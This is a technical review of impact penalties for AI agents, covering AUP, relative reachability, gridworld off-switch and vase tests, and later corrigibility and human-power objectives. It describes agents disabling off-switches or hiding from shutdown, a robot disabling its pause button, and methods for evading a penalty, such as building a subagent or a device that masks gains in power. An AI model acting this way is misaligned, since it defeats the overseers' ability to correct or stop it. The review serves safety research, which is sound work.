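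Another participant replied that relative reachability could get the same benefit if the designer described states by a few chosen features and left out the colour of the wall. He thought the two methods were much closer than Turner claimed, and that Turner's arguments for AUP would apply equally to relative reachability with a symmetric penalty.

Turner worried that this combination would give an agent a reason to stop people from doing anything new. When people respond to an agent's action, they usually make some new states reachable, and the penalty would count those gains. Krakovna answered that the stepwise baseline includes people's reactions once the agent has acted, so the agent gains nothing by suppressing them afterwards. Turner agreed that an agent could reasonably prefer actions that cause less upheaval, but he feared that the agent might restrict people in advance. A function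 that works tolerably with a few auxiliary rewards may therefore cause more trouble when the list of aims includes every state.

By 2019, Turner and his co-authors had moved closer to Krakovna's view. They attributed AUP's better results to its stepwise baseline and its use of absolute value, and they expected relative reachability to pass all five of their gridworld tests if it used both. They still expected AUP to be easier to scale up, because relative reachability compares every pair of states. In a world with 1,000 states, it has to compare a million pairs, whereas AUP with 30 auxiliary rewards has to learn 30 Q-functions.

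### The 2020 revision

Turner's revision starts from a single auxiliary reward that is 1 whenever the agent is active and 0 otherwise. He thought this was a good proxy for power, since gathering resources and avoiding deactivation both help an agent survive. But a very capable agent might build a machine that monitors its behaviour and intervenes whenever the agent tries to survive for survival's sake, keeping its chances of survival at their old level. The agent could then gain power for its real task while its measured ability to survive stayed the same.

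To close this loophole, Turner made the agent's own task reward R the auxiliary reward. An agent seeks power in order to earn more R, he reasoned, so a designer should penalize it for becoming more able to earn R. The agent actually maximizes R minus a penalty, but it can never obtain more of that than it could obtain of R alone. Limiting its attainable R therefore limits both. The penalty is now

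λ · |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)| / Q_R(s, ∅)

This formula penalizes the agent for doing its job, because Q_R(s, a) includes the reward that the action brings immediately. Turner next changed it to compare only what the agent could earn from the following step onwards. If V_a is the expected attainable reward after action a, and V_∅ is the same quantity after the no-op, the numerator becomes |V_a − V_∅|. The agent can then collect any amount of immediate reward without penalty, as long as what it can earn later doesn't change. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, noted that this is safe only if collecting immediate reward is itself safe.

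He then changed the denominator to V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅), which is how much the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. If this is zero, doing nothing is already optimal and the agent should do nothing. The old scaling could penalize a dangerous gain less than a safer one. Suppose 1 is the most any agent could earn. Turner guessed that an agent could go from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful and taking basic security precautions, but that going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power from people. The old scaling counts the first change as 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and the second as only 0.09/0.9, or 0.1. Without rollouts, the old penalty also almost vanishes when shutdown is still several steps away.

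Only after these changes did he drop the charge for losses:

penalty = λ · max(V_a − V_∅, 0) / [V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅)]

The original penalty counted losses to protect goals that people might care about later. Once R is the only reward in the formula, a loss means only that the agent has become less able to do its own task. A cautious agent often accepts such losses by passing up the plan that would earn the most, and Turner didn't want to penalize that caution. A symmetric penalty would also penalize an agent for using an opportunity that can be used only once, such as picking up the last coin in a room, because it can earn nothing more there afterward.

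### The off-switch check

Turner tried the revised formula in a gridworld where the agent can reach its goal only by first disabling its off-switch. Under the original formula, which compares each action with one step of inaction, the agent disables the switch whenever λ is 1 or less. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so PENALTY equals SCALE and the agent receives 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, the agent leaves the switch alone, but it also has no reason to reach any other goal that ends the episode. Under the revised formula, the agent disables the switch only when λ is 0.125 or less.

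The formula suggests a less flattering explanation for what looks like a large improvement. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, the agent is walking there by the shortest route, and a no-op leaves it where it is. Each step before the last raises V_a slightly above V_∅. The denominator is γ times that difference, so the penalty per step is λ/γ, which is just over λ when γ is close to 1. The final step has no penalty because no further reward is available after it. If the route has eight penalized steps, the penalties outweigh the reward when λ rises above roughly one eighth.

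Disabling the switch at the last moment also incurs a penalty of λ/γ. It saves the agent's entire future reward, but the denominator has grown in proportion to that reward. An agent walking just as far across an empty room would therefore give up at about the same λ. The rescaling keeps the penalty from vanishing, but in this setting it also makes the penalty for resisting shutdown the same as for an ordinary step.

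Krakovna suspected a problem of this kind. She thought the task reward and the penalty directly opposed each other, so the agent would either do nothing or simply maximize its reward, depending on λ. She proposed a test in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. The method would have to produce the first behaviour rather than just switch between the other two as λ changed. Turner called it an open question whether his formula would favour mild plans in richer environments.

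### What the revision leaves out

Krakovna also objected that the revised method can't prevent side effects even in principle. If an AI system earns reward for designing viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape, the resulting pandemic might kill everyone without making the system any better at designing viruses. The revised penalty would then be zero for the pandemic but positive for reading a biology textbook. The original AUP could at least penalize the losses that its auxiliary rewards covered. She said she was objecting publicly so that readers would not take the new version for the field's standard approach.

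Turner replied that he was trying to deal with superintelligent agents, which might have large effects mainly through power. He agreed that the method was unsuitable for preventing ordinary side effects, and that his equations didn't work as well as he had hoped. But he pointed out that a superintelligent agent could also defeat the older penalties by using the kind of device described earlier, which hides changes in attainable utility.

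Rohin Shah questioned the idea of pursuing a goal without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make many paper clips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make the staff work longer hours or switch to a steel that caused fewer defects. He couldn't tell which of these would count as increasing capacity. Turner thought these were good questions but still believed there was a natural concept behind his example.

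Stuart Armstrong found a way for an agent to evade the revised measure by building a second agent, or subagent. Ofer, a commenter on Turner's work, had raised the problem first. Suppose the subagent takes ten turns to build. The agent programs it as follows:

- If construction finishes on turn 10, the subagent holds its builder still on turn 11 and starts maximizing R on turn 12.
- If construction finishes on turn 11, the subagent starts maximizing R on turn 12 without any delay.

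On each turn, the agent can therefore expect the same future reward whether it continues building or does nothing, so V_a equals V_∅ and the penalty is zero. The agent ends up with a powerful subagent that maximizes R without any penalty. Armstrong assumed that building the subagent was close to the best plan for R. If it were exactly the best, the denominator would be zero too, and Turner's rule would make the agent do nothing.

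A different function f wouldn't help, since the symmetric and truncated functions are also zero when there is no difference. Armstrong traced the problem to the definition of attainable reward, which depends on what the agent can do later. An agent that can restrict its own future actions can change that quantity as it likes. Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether another design would remove the incentive. None of his changes had fixed the problem, and he took this as some, but not strong, evidence that it was harder than the ones he had solved.

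He later added a broader warning that the proposal treats a reward function as specifying an agent's goal, which he had come to see as a serious misconception. He had come to view reward as a signal that changes an AI system during training, much like a learning rate set separately for each piece of data. This weakens the first step of the revision. Limiting how much R an agent could earn makes sense if the agent is trying to earn R, but training on R might produce a system that seeks power for some other purpose.

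### Later uses of the symmetric form

Turner returned to the absolute difference in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). One chapter repeats the 2019 formula, and another applies AUP to SafeLife, a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. The SafeLife formula divides the sum of absolute differences by the number of auxiliary rewards and omits SCALE.

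Most of the SafeLife experiments used a single auxiliary reward. The agent first explored at random, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which then served as the reward. Across four tasks, agents with the AUP penalty caused about 28 to 75 per cent as many side effects as agents trained by the same algorithm without it. Turner didn't include a truncated or increases-only version in the comparison, so the results support AUP but don't show that its function is better than those alternatives. He also wrote that the thesis offered no reliable way to keep AI agents from seeking power.

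Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the absolute difference but replace Q-values with scores that overseers, such as smaller AI models, give to each possible action. A score above the baseline action's score therefore adds as much to the penalty as a score the same distance below it.

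## What the gridworld experiments show

In 2019, two research teams compared truncated and symmetric penalties in gridworlds. They used ablation studies, which change one part of a method at a time to see which parts matter. Krakovna and colleagues published theirs in the revised version of their relative reachability paper, and Turner and colleagues published theirs in their paper on AUP. On most tasks, the choice between the two penalties made no difference. The exceptions were a task with a vase on a conveyor belt, where the truncated penalty did better with one of the baselines, and a task with an off-switch, where the symmetric penalty did better.

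### How the two studies worked

Krakovna and colleagues trained tabular Q-learning agents, which store an estimate of future reward for each state-action pair, for 10,000 episodes. The agents explored less and less over the first 9,000 episodes and not at all over the last 1,000. The researchers combined three baselines (starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction) with three measures of change: relative reachability, attainable utility, and unreachability, the older penalty for losing the ability to return to the baseline. They ran relative reachability and attainable utility both with a function that penalizes only decreases and with one that penalizes all changes. They ran the two reachability measures with and without discounting, but left out undiscounted attainable utility because it had trouble converging. The results are averages over 20 random seeds.

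For each penalty on each task, the team tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. This measure records whether the agent did the task safely. A penalty therefore passed a task if at least one of the eight values worked, even if the others did not, and failed only if none did. A designer outside a test would have no such hidden score to use when choosing β.

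Turner and colleagues instead kept λ at 0.67 for AUP and its variants on every task. They drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random, each of which gives every state a value between 0 and 1. One agent, called Model-free AUP, learned the Q-values for these rewards over 6,000 episodes and compared each action with a single no-op. The main AUP agent and its other variants borrowed those Q-values and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment, using inaction rollouts. The five tasks were:

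- Options: reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner.
- Damage: reach a goal without bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- Correction: leave an off-switch alone, although the agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch within two steps.
- Offset: rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back.
- Interference: reach a goal without stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

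The table gives the outcomes. "Decrease AUP" is the truncated version of AUP, and "Standard" is an agent with no penalty.

| Agent | Baseline | Function | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUP | Stepwise | Symmetric | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Decrease AUP | Stepwise | Truncated | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
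| Model-free AUP | Stepwise, no rollouts | Symmetric | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting state AUP | Starting state | Symmetric | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction AUP | Inaction | Symmetric | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Truncated | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Standard | None | None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The first two rows show the effect of penalizing all changes rather than only decreases, because AUP and Decrease AUP are otherwise identical. Their results differ only on Correction. Comparing AUP with relative reachability is less informative, since those agents also differ in their baseline, their aims and the weight of the penalty (relative reachability had λ = 0.2).

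### Tasks where the function made no difference

In the box task, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent 50 points for reaching the goal and took away 1 for each move. With relative reachability and attainable utility, the agent took the safe route under every baseline, whether the penalty counted only losses or all changes. The definitions predict that this choice makes no difference in a world that changes only when the agent acts, because without discounting the agent's actions produce no gains to penalize. Unreachability failed with every baseline, which is an example of the "what the hell effect".

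The sushi task does contain an event that the agent can prevent, which is a person eating a dish from the belt. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off first. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to interfere, whether the penalty counted only losses or all changes. With the two inaction baselines, the agent came close to the best possible score under every penalty.

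The symmetric penalty did not do better here, although it discourages interference by penalizing the gain from saving the sushi. The task was a poor test of whether this extra deterrent helps, because it gave the agent no incentive to interfere. Even with no penalty, an agent scored 0.8 out of a best possible 1.

### Rescuing a vase and putting it back

The vase task is similar, except that people want the agent to intervene. The agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. The episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent loses no points for moving. Offsetting here means putting the vase back on the belt afterwards.

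Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the inaction baseline, undiscounted relative reachability led to offsetting when it was symmetric but not when it was truncated. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose half of all states require an intact vase, β = 2, and 15 steps remain after the vase has broken in the baseline.

1. The agent takes the vase off the belt and earns 50 points.
2. In the baseline, the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks. The agent can now reach twice as many states as it could have reached from the baseline.
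3. The truncated penalty ignores this gain. The symmetric penalty is 2 × 1/2, or 1 point, at every step for as long as the vase stays whole.
4. If the agent leaves the vase where it is, the symmetric penalty adds up to 15 points.
5. If the agent returns the vase to the belt and it breaks five steps later than in the baseline, the penalty stops after 5 points.

Returning the vase therefore saves the agent 10 points under the symmetric penalty and none under the truncated one. Changing β doesn't help, because at any positive value a shorter period of penalties means a smaller total penalty, and returning the vase itself loses no points.

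The stepwise baseline changes the totals because the rescue counts only once and putting the vase back counts as a new loss. The table below uses the same figures and assumes rollouts for the stepwise rows, with the full penalty for a lasting change.

| Baseline | Function | Total if the vase stays safe | Total if the agent puts it back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inaction | Truncated | 50 | 50 |
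| Inaction | Symmetric | 35 | 45 |
| Stepwise inaction | Truncated | 50 | 49 |
| Stepwise inaction | Symmetric | 49 | 48 |

This matches the experiments, in which every penalty with the stepwise baseline performed well on the vase task. The AUP results are consistent with this, since AUP and Decrease AUP both passed Offset, while Inaction AUP put the vase back.

The first row is a tie, so the truncated penalty gives the agent no reason to keep the vase safe either. The agent passes because, with no incentive either way, it rarely goes back to undo its work. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on this task.

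The truncated penalty also loses its advantage with discounting. With γ = 0.99, relative reachability produced offsetting under both penalty functions. Discounting makes the rescue count as a small loss at every step, and the agent benefits from removing even a small loss when moving doesn't reduce its reward. Discounted attainable utility with truncation sometimes avoided offsetting, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to convergence problems.

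Deducting 1 point for each move, as in the box task, might have separated the two functions again. Suppose returning the vase takes three moves and the broken-vase states are four steps further away, so that each counts as a loss of about 4 per cent. With the figures used above, putting the vase back would save roughly 0.4 points under the discounted truncated penalty and 10 under the symmetric one. The three moves would lose the agent 3 points, so only the symmetric agent would find the return worthwhile. The experiment as designed could detect whether there was a penalty for the rescue, but not whether it was large.

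### Disabling the off-switch

In Correction, the best outcome is for the agent to accept shutdown and never reach its goal. Decrease AUP failed because avoiding shutdown doesn't lower any of the agent's attainable utilities, as with the factory robot that hides.

The results from Krakovna and colleagues support the same conclusion. With the inaction baseline, agents given the truncated versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, while those given the symmetric versions left it alone. This held for relative reachability with and without discounting. (The table of these results has the vase task's caption, evidently by mistake.) The truncated versions failed at all eight values of β, because scaling up a penalty of zero leaves it at zero.

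Together with the vase results, this creates a difficulty for a designer who uses the inaction baseline.

| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Vase | Off-switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truncated, undiscounted | Pass | Fail |
| Truncated, discounted | Fail | Fail |
| Symmetric, undiscounted | Fail | Pass |
| Symmetric, discounted | Fail | Pass |

Only undiscounted unreachability passed both tasks. It probably passed because an agent that has disabled its off switch can no longer reach the baseline state, in which the agent is off. But unreachability fails the box task.

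AUP passed both Correction and Offset by combining the symmetric function with the stepwise baseline and rollouts. But in 2020, Krakovna and colleagues recommended running the baseline from the start of the episode, because of cases like the open door. A designer who follows this advice must again choose between passing Offset (the vase) and passing Correction (the off-switch).

### Why the symmetric function is not enough

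Model-free AUP uses the symmetric function and still disabled the switch, because it has no rollouts to show that waiting leads to shutdown.

Turner and colleagues explained this with one auxiliary reward that pays 1 for every step on which the agent is on. An agent that disables the switch at the first step stays on indefinitely, and its attainable utility is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.996, the attainable utility of disabling the off-switch is 1/(1 − γ), or 250. If the agent waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so the paper gives the attainable utility of waiting as γ/(1 − γ), or 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1. If disabling were compared with actual shutdown, after which the agent earns nothing, the penalty would be 250.

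The figure of 1 is, if anything, too high, because it assumes that the agent earns nothing while it waits. By the paper's definition of the reward, the agent is still on during that step and earns reward for it, so both choices are worth 250 and the difference is zero. The penalty becomes large only at the second step, when one more no-op would mean shutdown, and the agent avoids the penalty by acting a step early.

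Rollouts remove this loophole. Turner and colleagues reported that the exact length of the rollouts didn't matter if they were long enough to include the relevant events.

A rough calculation explains the three agents' decisions at λ = 0.67. Reaching the goal earns 1 point but ends the episode, which incurs a penalty of about λ under either function.

| Agent | Penalty for disabling the switch | Penalty for reaching the goal | Reward left over |
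| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUP | About 0.67 | About 0.67 | −0.34 |
| Decrease AUP | 0 | About 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Model-free AUP | Close to 0 | About 0.67 | 0.33 |

An agent that does nothing and accepts shutdown scores 0, and only under AUP is that better than disabling the switch. On these figures, if λ were below about 0.5, the two penalties together would no longer outweigh the reward, and an AUP agent would disable the switch too. Half of the combined penalty arises because the episode ends at the goal, which is a feature of the task unrelated to resisting shutdown.

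### Where the two studies disagree

Both teams tested the starting state as a baseline for the off-switch task, and they got opposite results. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with this baseline left the switch alone, whichever function the penalty used. They suggested that this was because disabling the switch is irreversible. In the other team's experiments, the starting state AUP agent disabled the switch.

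The tuning may explain the conflict. Turner and colleagues noted that Starting state AUP leaves the switch alone when λ is greater than 1, but they ran the comparison with λ = 0.67. The other team chose β separately for this task, from a range up to 300. An agent that never does anything gets the best possible score on this task, so the hidden performance measure is highest when β is large enough to keep the agent from acting at all.

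Relative reachability and AUP also differ in how strongly they respond to an irreversible change. Disabling the switch puts every state with a working switch permanently out of reach, which might halve average reachability over all states. Attainable utility for random auxiliary rewards falls much less, because the agent needs only one good state for each reward. If each reachable state has a random value between 0 and 1, the best of 80 states is worth 0.988 on average, and the best of 40 is worth 0.976. Halving the agent's options therefore lowers its attainable utility by only about 1 per cent. This can't be the whole explanation, since the attainable utility measure that Krakovna and colleagues tested also passed with the starting state.

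The off-switch result did not hold in the off-switch level of the older *AI Safety Gridworlds* suite, where an interrupted agent stays stuck in place and the episode continues. The penalty depends on what an agent could still achieve after being stopped, according to the designer's model. With random rewards, a frozen agent would keep collecting its current state's reward, which averages 0.5 per step, while a free agent could collect nearly 1. Escaping interruption would then count as a gain of about 125 instead of 250 at γ = 0.996. That would weaken the penalty without removing it, so other features of that level probably contributed to the failure.

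### The untested cost of penalizing gains

Krakovna and colleagues reported that symmetric penalties protect the off-switch, but warned that these penalties can also make it harder for an agent to bring about desirable change. They ran no experiment to support this warning. The vase rescue comes closest to testing it, and agents with symmetric penalties and the stepwise baseline passed in both studies.

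The test was easy, though, because the agent was rewarded directly for the rescue and the researchers chose β to suit the task. If half of all states require an intact vase, the symmetric penalty for the rescue is about β/2, counted once. The agent should then rescue the vase for any β below 100 and leave it to break at 300, the highest value tested. An undiscounted truncated penalty would permit the rescue at every value. The published results give only the score at the best β, so they would not show this difference.

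The AUP result is weaker than the constant λ of 0.67 across all five tasks suggests, because random auxiliary rewards respond as weakly to gained states as to lost ones. If saving the vase doubles the number of reachable states from 40 to 80, the scaled symmetric penalty is about 0.008, against a reward of 1. The same penalty can still deter the agent from wedging a crate in a corner, since with γ = 0.996 a two-step detour reduces the reward by less than 1 per cent. Both effects are too small to show whether a symmetric penalty would discourage a major improvement.

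Neither study included a task that offers the agent two harmless plans, one of which preserves or creates many more options than the other, as in the earlier flooding warehouse example. A proper test would use such a task to compare the two functions over a range of β, with aims that respond to the improvement.

Neither team tested relative reachability with the symmetric function and the stepwise baseline on the off-switch task, though both had reason to. Krakovna and colleagues had no stepwise results for that task because their method of computing rollouts assumed a deterministic environment, and the off-switch environment is not deterministic. In his thesis, Turner repeated the prediction that this combination would pass all five tasks, now without hedging, but he reprinted the original ablation without a new run. The prediction is reasonable, since each component worked separately.

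### Experiments since 2019

No later experiment appears to have compared truncated and symmetric penalties. The largest study of AUP is *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), the source of the thesis's SafeLife chapter. It tested five kinds of agent: two with no side-effect penalty, two with symmetric versions of AUP, and one with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value.

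The SafeLife results give some indirect evidence about Krakovna's worry, because three of the four tasks rewarded the agent for creating living cells in marked areas. If a symmetric penalty generally prevented useful changes, reward should have fallen. Turner's thesis reports mixed results. On the task with randomly spawning cells, the AUP agent earned 11 per cent more reward than an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. It also did better on the easiest creation task, but it earned less on a version with more fragile patterns. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving entirely. The experiments did not include a truncated version of the penalty, so we cannot tell whether ignoring gains would have avoided either problem.

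The SafeLife experiments can't settle the other half of the dispute either, because the tasks have no off-switch and the formula compares each action with a single no-op, the comparison that failed in Correction.

Recent work has used one approach or the other without a controlled comparison of the two. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline and aims to penalize only actions with negative effects, which is closer to Krakovna's position. Overman and Bayati keep the absolute difference for language-model agents and adjust its weight after each observed success or failure. Their guarantee requires that a large enough weight always makes the agent fall back on its baseline action. A truncated penalty would break this requirement, because no weight could deter an action that every overseer scored above the baseline. This is a mathematical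 reason to prefer the absolute difference in their method, but it doesn't measure how much useful work the agent gives up.

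## Handling lost options and gained power separately

With the two inaction baselines, the truncated penalties tested in 2019 failed to protect the off-switch. A symmetric penalty can protect the off-switch but also penalizes an agent for rescuing a vase. Designers can avoid this choice if they stop using one function to handle every change. They can give gains and losses different weights, protect the off-switch with a separate mechanism, or measure what people can do instead of what the agent can do.

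### Different weights for gains and losses

Let L and G again be the weighted sums of the agent's losses and gains. A more general penalty is

a × L + b × G

The truncated penalty has a = 1 and b = 0, the symmetric penalty has a = b = 1, and the increases-only penalty in Turner's 2020 revision has a = 0 and b = 1. Krakovna and colleagues' family of measures allows any values of a and b, but neither of the 2019 studies tried values between 0 and 1.

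Since G − L is the agent's net gain in average reachability A, the penalty can also be written as

(a + b) × L + b × [A(sₜ) − A(s′ₜ)]

So b sets how heavily the agent is penalized for becoming more able overall. In the two-vase world, breaking a vase incurs a penalty of βa/2 and preventing a break incurs βb/2. Any b between 0 and a therefore penalizes causing the damage more than preventing it, as Krakovna wanted, while still discouraging gains in power.

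The difficulty is choosing b. Suppose β = 100 and a = 1. The factory robot described earlier can earn 10 extra points by hiding from shutdown, which raises its average attainable utility by 0.5. Suppose another agent can earn 20 points by saving a vase, which raises its average reachability by 0.5.

| b | Penalty for either gain | Robot facing shutdown | Agent that could save the vase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
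| 0 (truncated) | 0 | Hides | Saves it |
| 0.1 | 5 | Hides | Saves it |
| 0.3 | 15 | Accepts shutdown | Saves it |
| 1 (symmetric) | 50 | Accepts shutdown | Lets it break |

Any b between 0.2 and 0.4 produces both desired behaviours. A symmetric penalty with β between 20 and 40 also does, but it cuts the penalty for smashing a vase from 50 to between 10 and 20. Unequal weights keep that penalty at 50 in every row.

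If the rescue were worth only 5 points, no value of b would work, because b penalizes all gains of the same size equally. For the same reason, unequal weights can't treat the closing gate differently depending on whether a supervisor or a faulty timer is closing it.

To choose b, a designer has to know roughly how much reward the agent could get by resisting correction and how much it would get from the least rewarding rescue that people still want. Trial and error is risky outside a simulation, since the designer may not discover that b is too low until the agent resists shutdown.

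### A separate mechanism for shutdown

Krakovna suggested in 2018 that a specialized technique might make an agent accept interruption without discouraging it from becoming more capable. The side-effect penalty could then stay truncated. One candidate is the safety layer in Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), which counteracts a utility-maximizing agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals. Holtman used a detailed model of such agents to prove that the layer works in a large set of non-hostile universes, but warned that hostile forces in other universes might be strong enough to break it.

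Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, puts obedience and low impact into one objective as separate terms. The agent receives five scores, listed here from the largest weight to the smallest:

1. Deference: 1 for waiting until a person approves the action or switches the agent off, and −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down.
2. Switch access: minus the absolute change in the probability that the off-switch works.
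3. Truthfulness: 1 if everything the agent tells people is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: minus the average absolute change in a set of auxiliary utilities.
5. The task reward, which can be at most B in size.

The weights are α₁ to α₅. Acting without approval lowers the deference score by 2, which reduces the total by 2α₁. Nayebi requires this loss to exceed 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, the most the agent could gain in truthfulness, low impact and task reward. No task reward within the bound can then make disobedience worthwhile.

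The objective separates shutdown from low impact, but its switch-access and low-impact terms both penalize gains as much as losses. An agent that raises a switch's chance of working from 50 to 100 per cent by repairing it gets the same switch-access penalty as one that lowers the chance from 50 per cent to zero. A truncated term, which penalizes only losses, would allow the repair. Because deference has the largest weight, a designer could probably truncate the low-impact term too without giving the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

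The symmetric low-impact term discourages rescues less than one might expect, because of its baseline. Nayebi assumes that the no-op leaves the world unchanged, so the agent compares its expectations after acting with its beliefs about the current state. If a vase is about to fall, an auxiliary utility that scores intact vases stays the same when the agent saves the vase and drops when the agent lets it fall. But the same comparison favours taking the sushi away from the person about to eat it.

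Protecting the switch doesn't stop an agent from gathering resources, so for longer tasks Nayebi adds a measure of how much control people have lost. The designer rates the risk of each action, and the agent may not take an action that would lead to a greater expected loss of control than a no-op. This rule is one-sided, like truncation, but it applies to people's control over the agent.

These safeguards require information that the simple penalties don't need. The designer has to identify the off-switch, judge whether messages are true and rate the risk of every action. The agent also has to receive people's replies separately from its other observations. This separation lets the agent in the gate example distinguish a supervisor's order to stop from a faulty timer, because only the order arrives as a reply.

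Nayebi also proves that people benefit on average if they switch the agent off whenever its action would be worse than shutdown, and if immediate shutdown isn't harmful on average. The second condition doesn't hold for the car on the motorway.

The guarantee for tasks with many steps has a much more restrictive condition. Each of three safety margins must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The margin for low impact is less than α₄, while M is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights each exceed α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, but the gridworld experiments used values such as 0.99. This limit on γ doesn't affect the guarantee for a single decision.

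### Whose abilities count

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure change "from the agent's perspective", as Heitzig and Potham (2026) put it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. People's gains and losses affect the penalty only if the agent's own abilities also change, so even Turner's ideal version doesn't directly count a user's gains.

An action can also increase the agent's abilities while reducing other people's, as in the earlier example of the storeroom key. The table below adds the reverse case, in which the robot gives the key away. It assumes that reachability is discounted and that nothing changes except how easily the robot and the employee can get in.

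| What the robot does | Truncated penalty on the robot's options | Symmetric penalty on the robot's options | Truncated penalty on the employee's options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the key from the employee | Zero | Positive | Positive |
| Gives the key to the employee | Positive | Positive | Zero |

If the designer applies truncation to the employee's options instead of the robot's, the robot is penalized for taking the key but not for giving it away.

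The same change could protect the off-switch without penalizing the agent's gains. If a robot hides from its supervisors or holds the gate open against them, they lose the ability to stop it, and this counts as a loss. If a faulty timer is closing the gate and the robot would let go on request, nobody has to lose anything. This approach requires a list of aims that includes some that need the robot to stop, and a model of what people can do in each state.

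### Other people's gains and losses

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives an agent extra reward based on how well others can do when they act after it. The agent finishes its task in some state s′, and V(s) is the reward that one of the others can expect from state s. The simplest version adds the average of V(s′) over a set of possible value functions to the agent's reward, so helping others raises that reward at the same rate as harming them lowers it.

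Another version replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. As in the derivation from future tasks, this cap amounts to a truncated penalty, which here applies to other people's losses. The paper gives an example with several agents who take turns playing with a doll. Under the simplest version, the first agent leaves the doll closer to most of the others. Under the truncated version, it leaves the doll where it was because moving it would put it further from one of them, so a small loss to one person can block an improvement for many.

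Crediting gains can make an agent very helpful while barely lowering its own reward. In a simulated workshop with one shared key, an agent that gives no weight to its colleague's reward leaves with the key. Returning it would lower the agent's reward by 1 point and raise the colleague's by 90, so the agent returns it if the colleague's reward has a weight above 1/90. If the weight is above 1, the agent lets the colleague use the key first, giving up 8 points so that the colleague gains 8.

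A large weight can also lead to interference. In another example, one agent gets upset when anyone walks through its garden. If the acting agent gives that agent's reward a weight of 10, the acting agent spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route.

A designer who uses either version needs a probability distribution over what other people value, expressed on comparable scales. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not try to work out how to obtain this distribution.

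*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) avoids that problem by rewarding a helper agent for how many different states another agent can reach. The helper estimates this from observed behaviour, without knowing the other agent's goals, and excludes variety caused by its own actions. But the reward depends on a total, so new options can make up for lost ones, as in the vase swap.

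### Rewarding human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, also reward gains for people, but make some losses hard or impossible to offset. They measure each person's power as X, the sum of the squared probabilities of attaining each possible goal, which is a version of the goal-based measure described earlier. If a person can choose among k goals with certainty, X is k. The robot's reward rises as the sum of 1/X over all people falls.

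Each additional option therefore matters less than the one before. If the robot takes one option from a person who has 100, it can make up for this by giving two to somebody else with 100, or five to somebody with 200. Reducing a person from two options to one raises the sum by 1/2. Someone else with two options contributes only 1/2 to the sum, so no gain to that person can make up for the loss.

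Gains to two such people could make up for the loss, however. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham use 1/X^ξ, where a larger ξ gives the least powerful more protection. If n people each start with two options, their combined gains can't make up for the loss as long as n is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person's last choice against the gains of 1,000 such people therefore takes a ξ of about 10.

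As with other totals, penalizing losses in X can still let the agent replace one of a person's options with another without penalty. Heitzig and Potham also mention using long-term human power as a constraint while the agent pursues another objective. The agent could be forbidden to let human power fall below its starting level. This would resemble truncation, but there might be no plan that satisfies the rule.

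To test the reward, Heitzig and Potham put a robot and a simulated person in a small gridworld with a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. A penalty on gains in human power would have discouraged this behavior.

The robot needs a list of goals people might have and a model of how they would act on each, including their habits, their mistakes and what they expect of one another. It doesn't need to know anyone's actual goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

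The calculation leaves out the robot's own power. If the robot does research and shares the results, it may gain more power than the people it is helping, because only the robot understands some of the findings. It also has a reason to keep itself running, since people can do less without its help. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, Heitzig and Potham find that the robot usually disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to use the buttons too often or thinks they depend heavily on its help. A robot that overestimates its usefulness could therefore disable the pause button, which people need to correct it.
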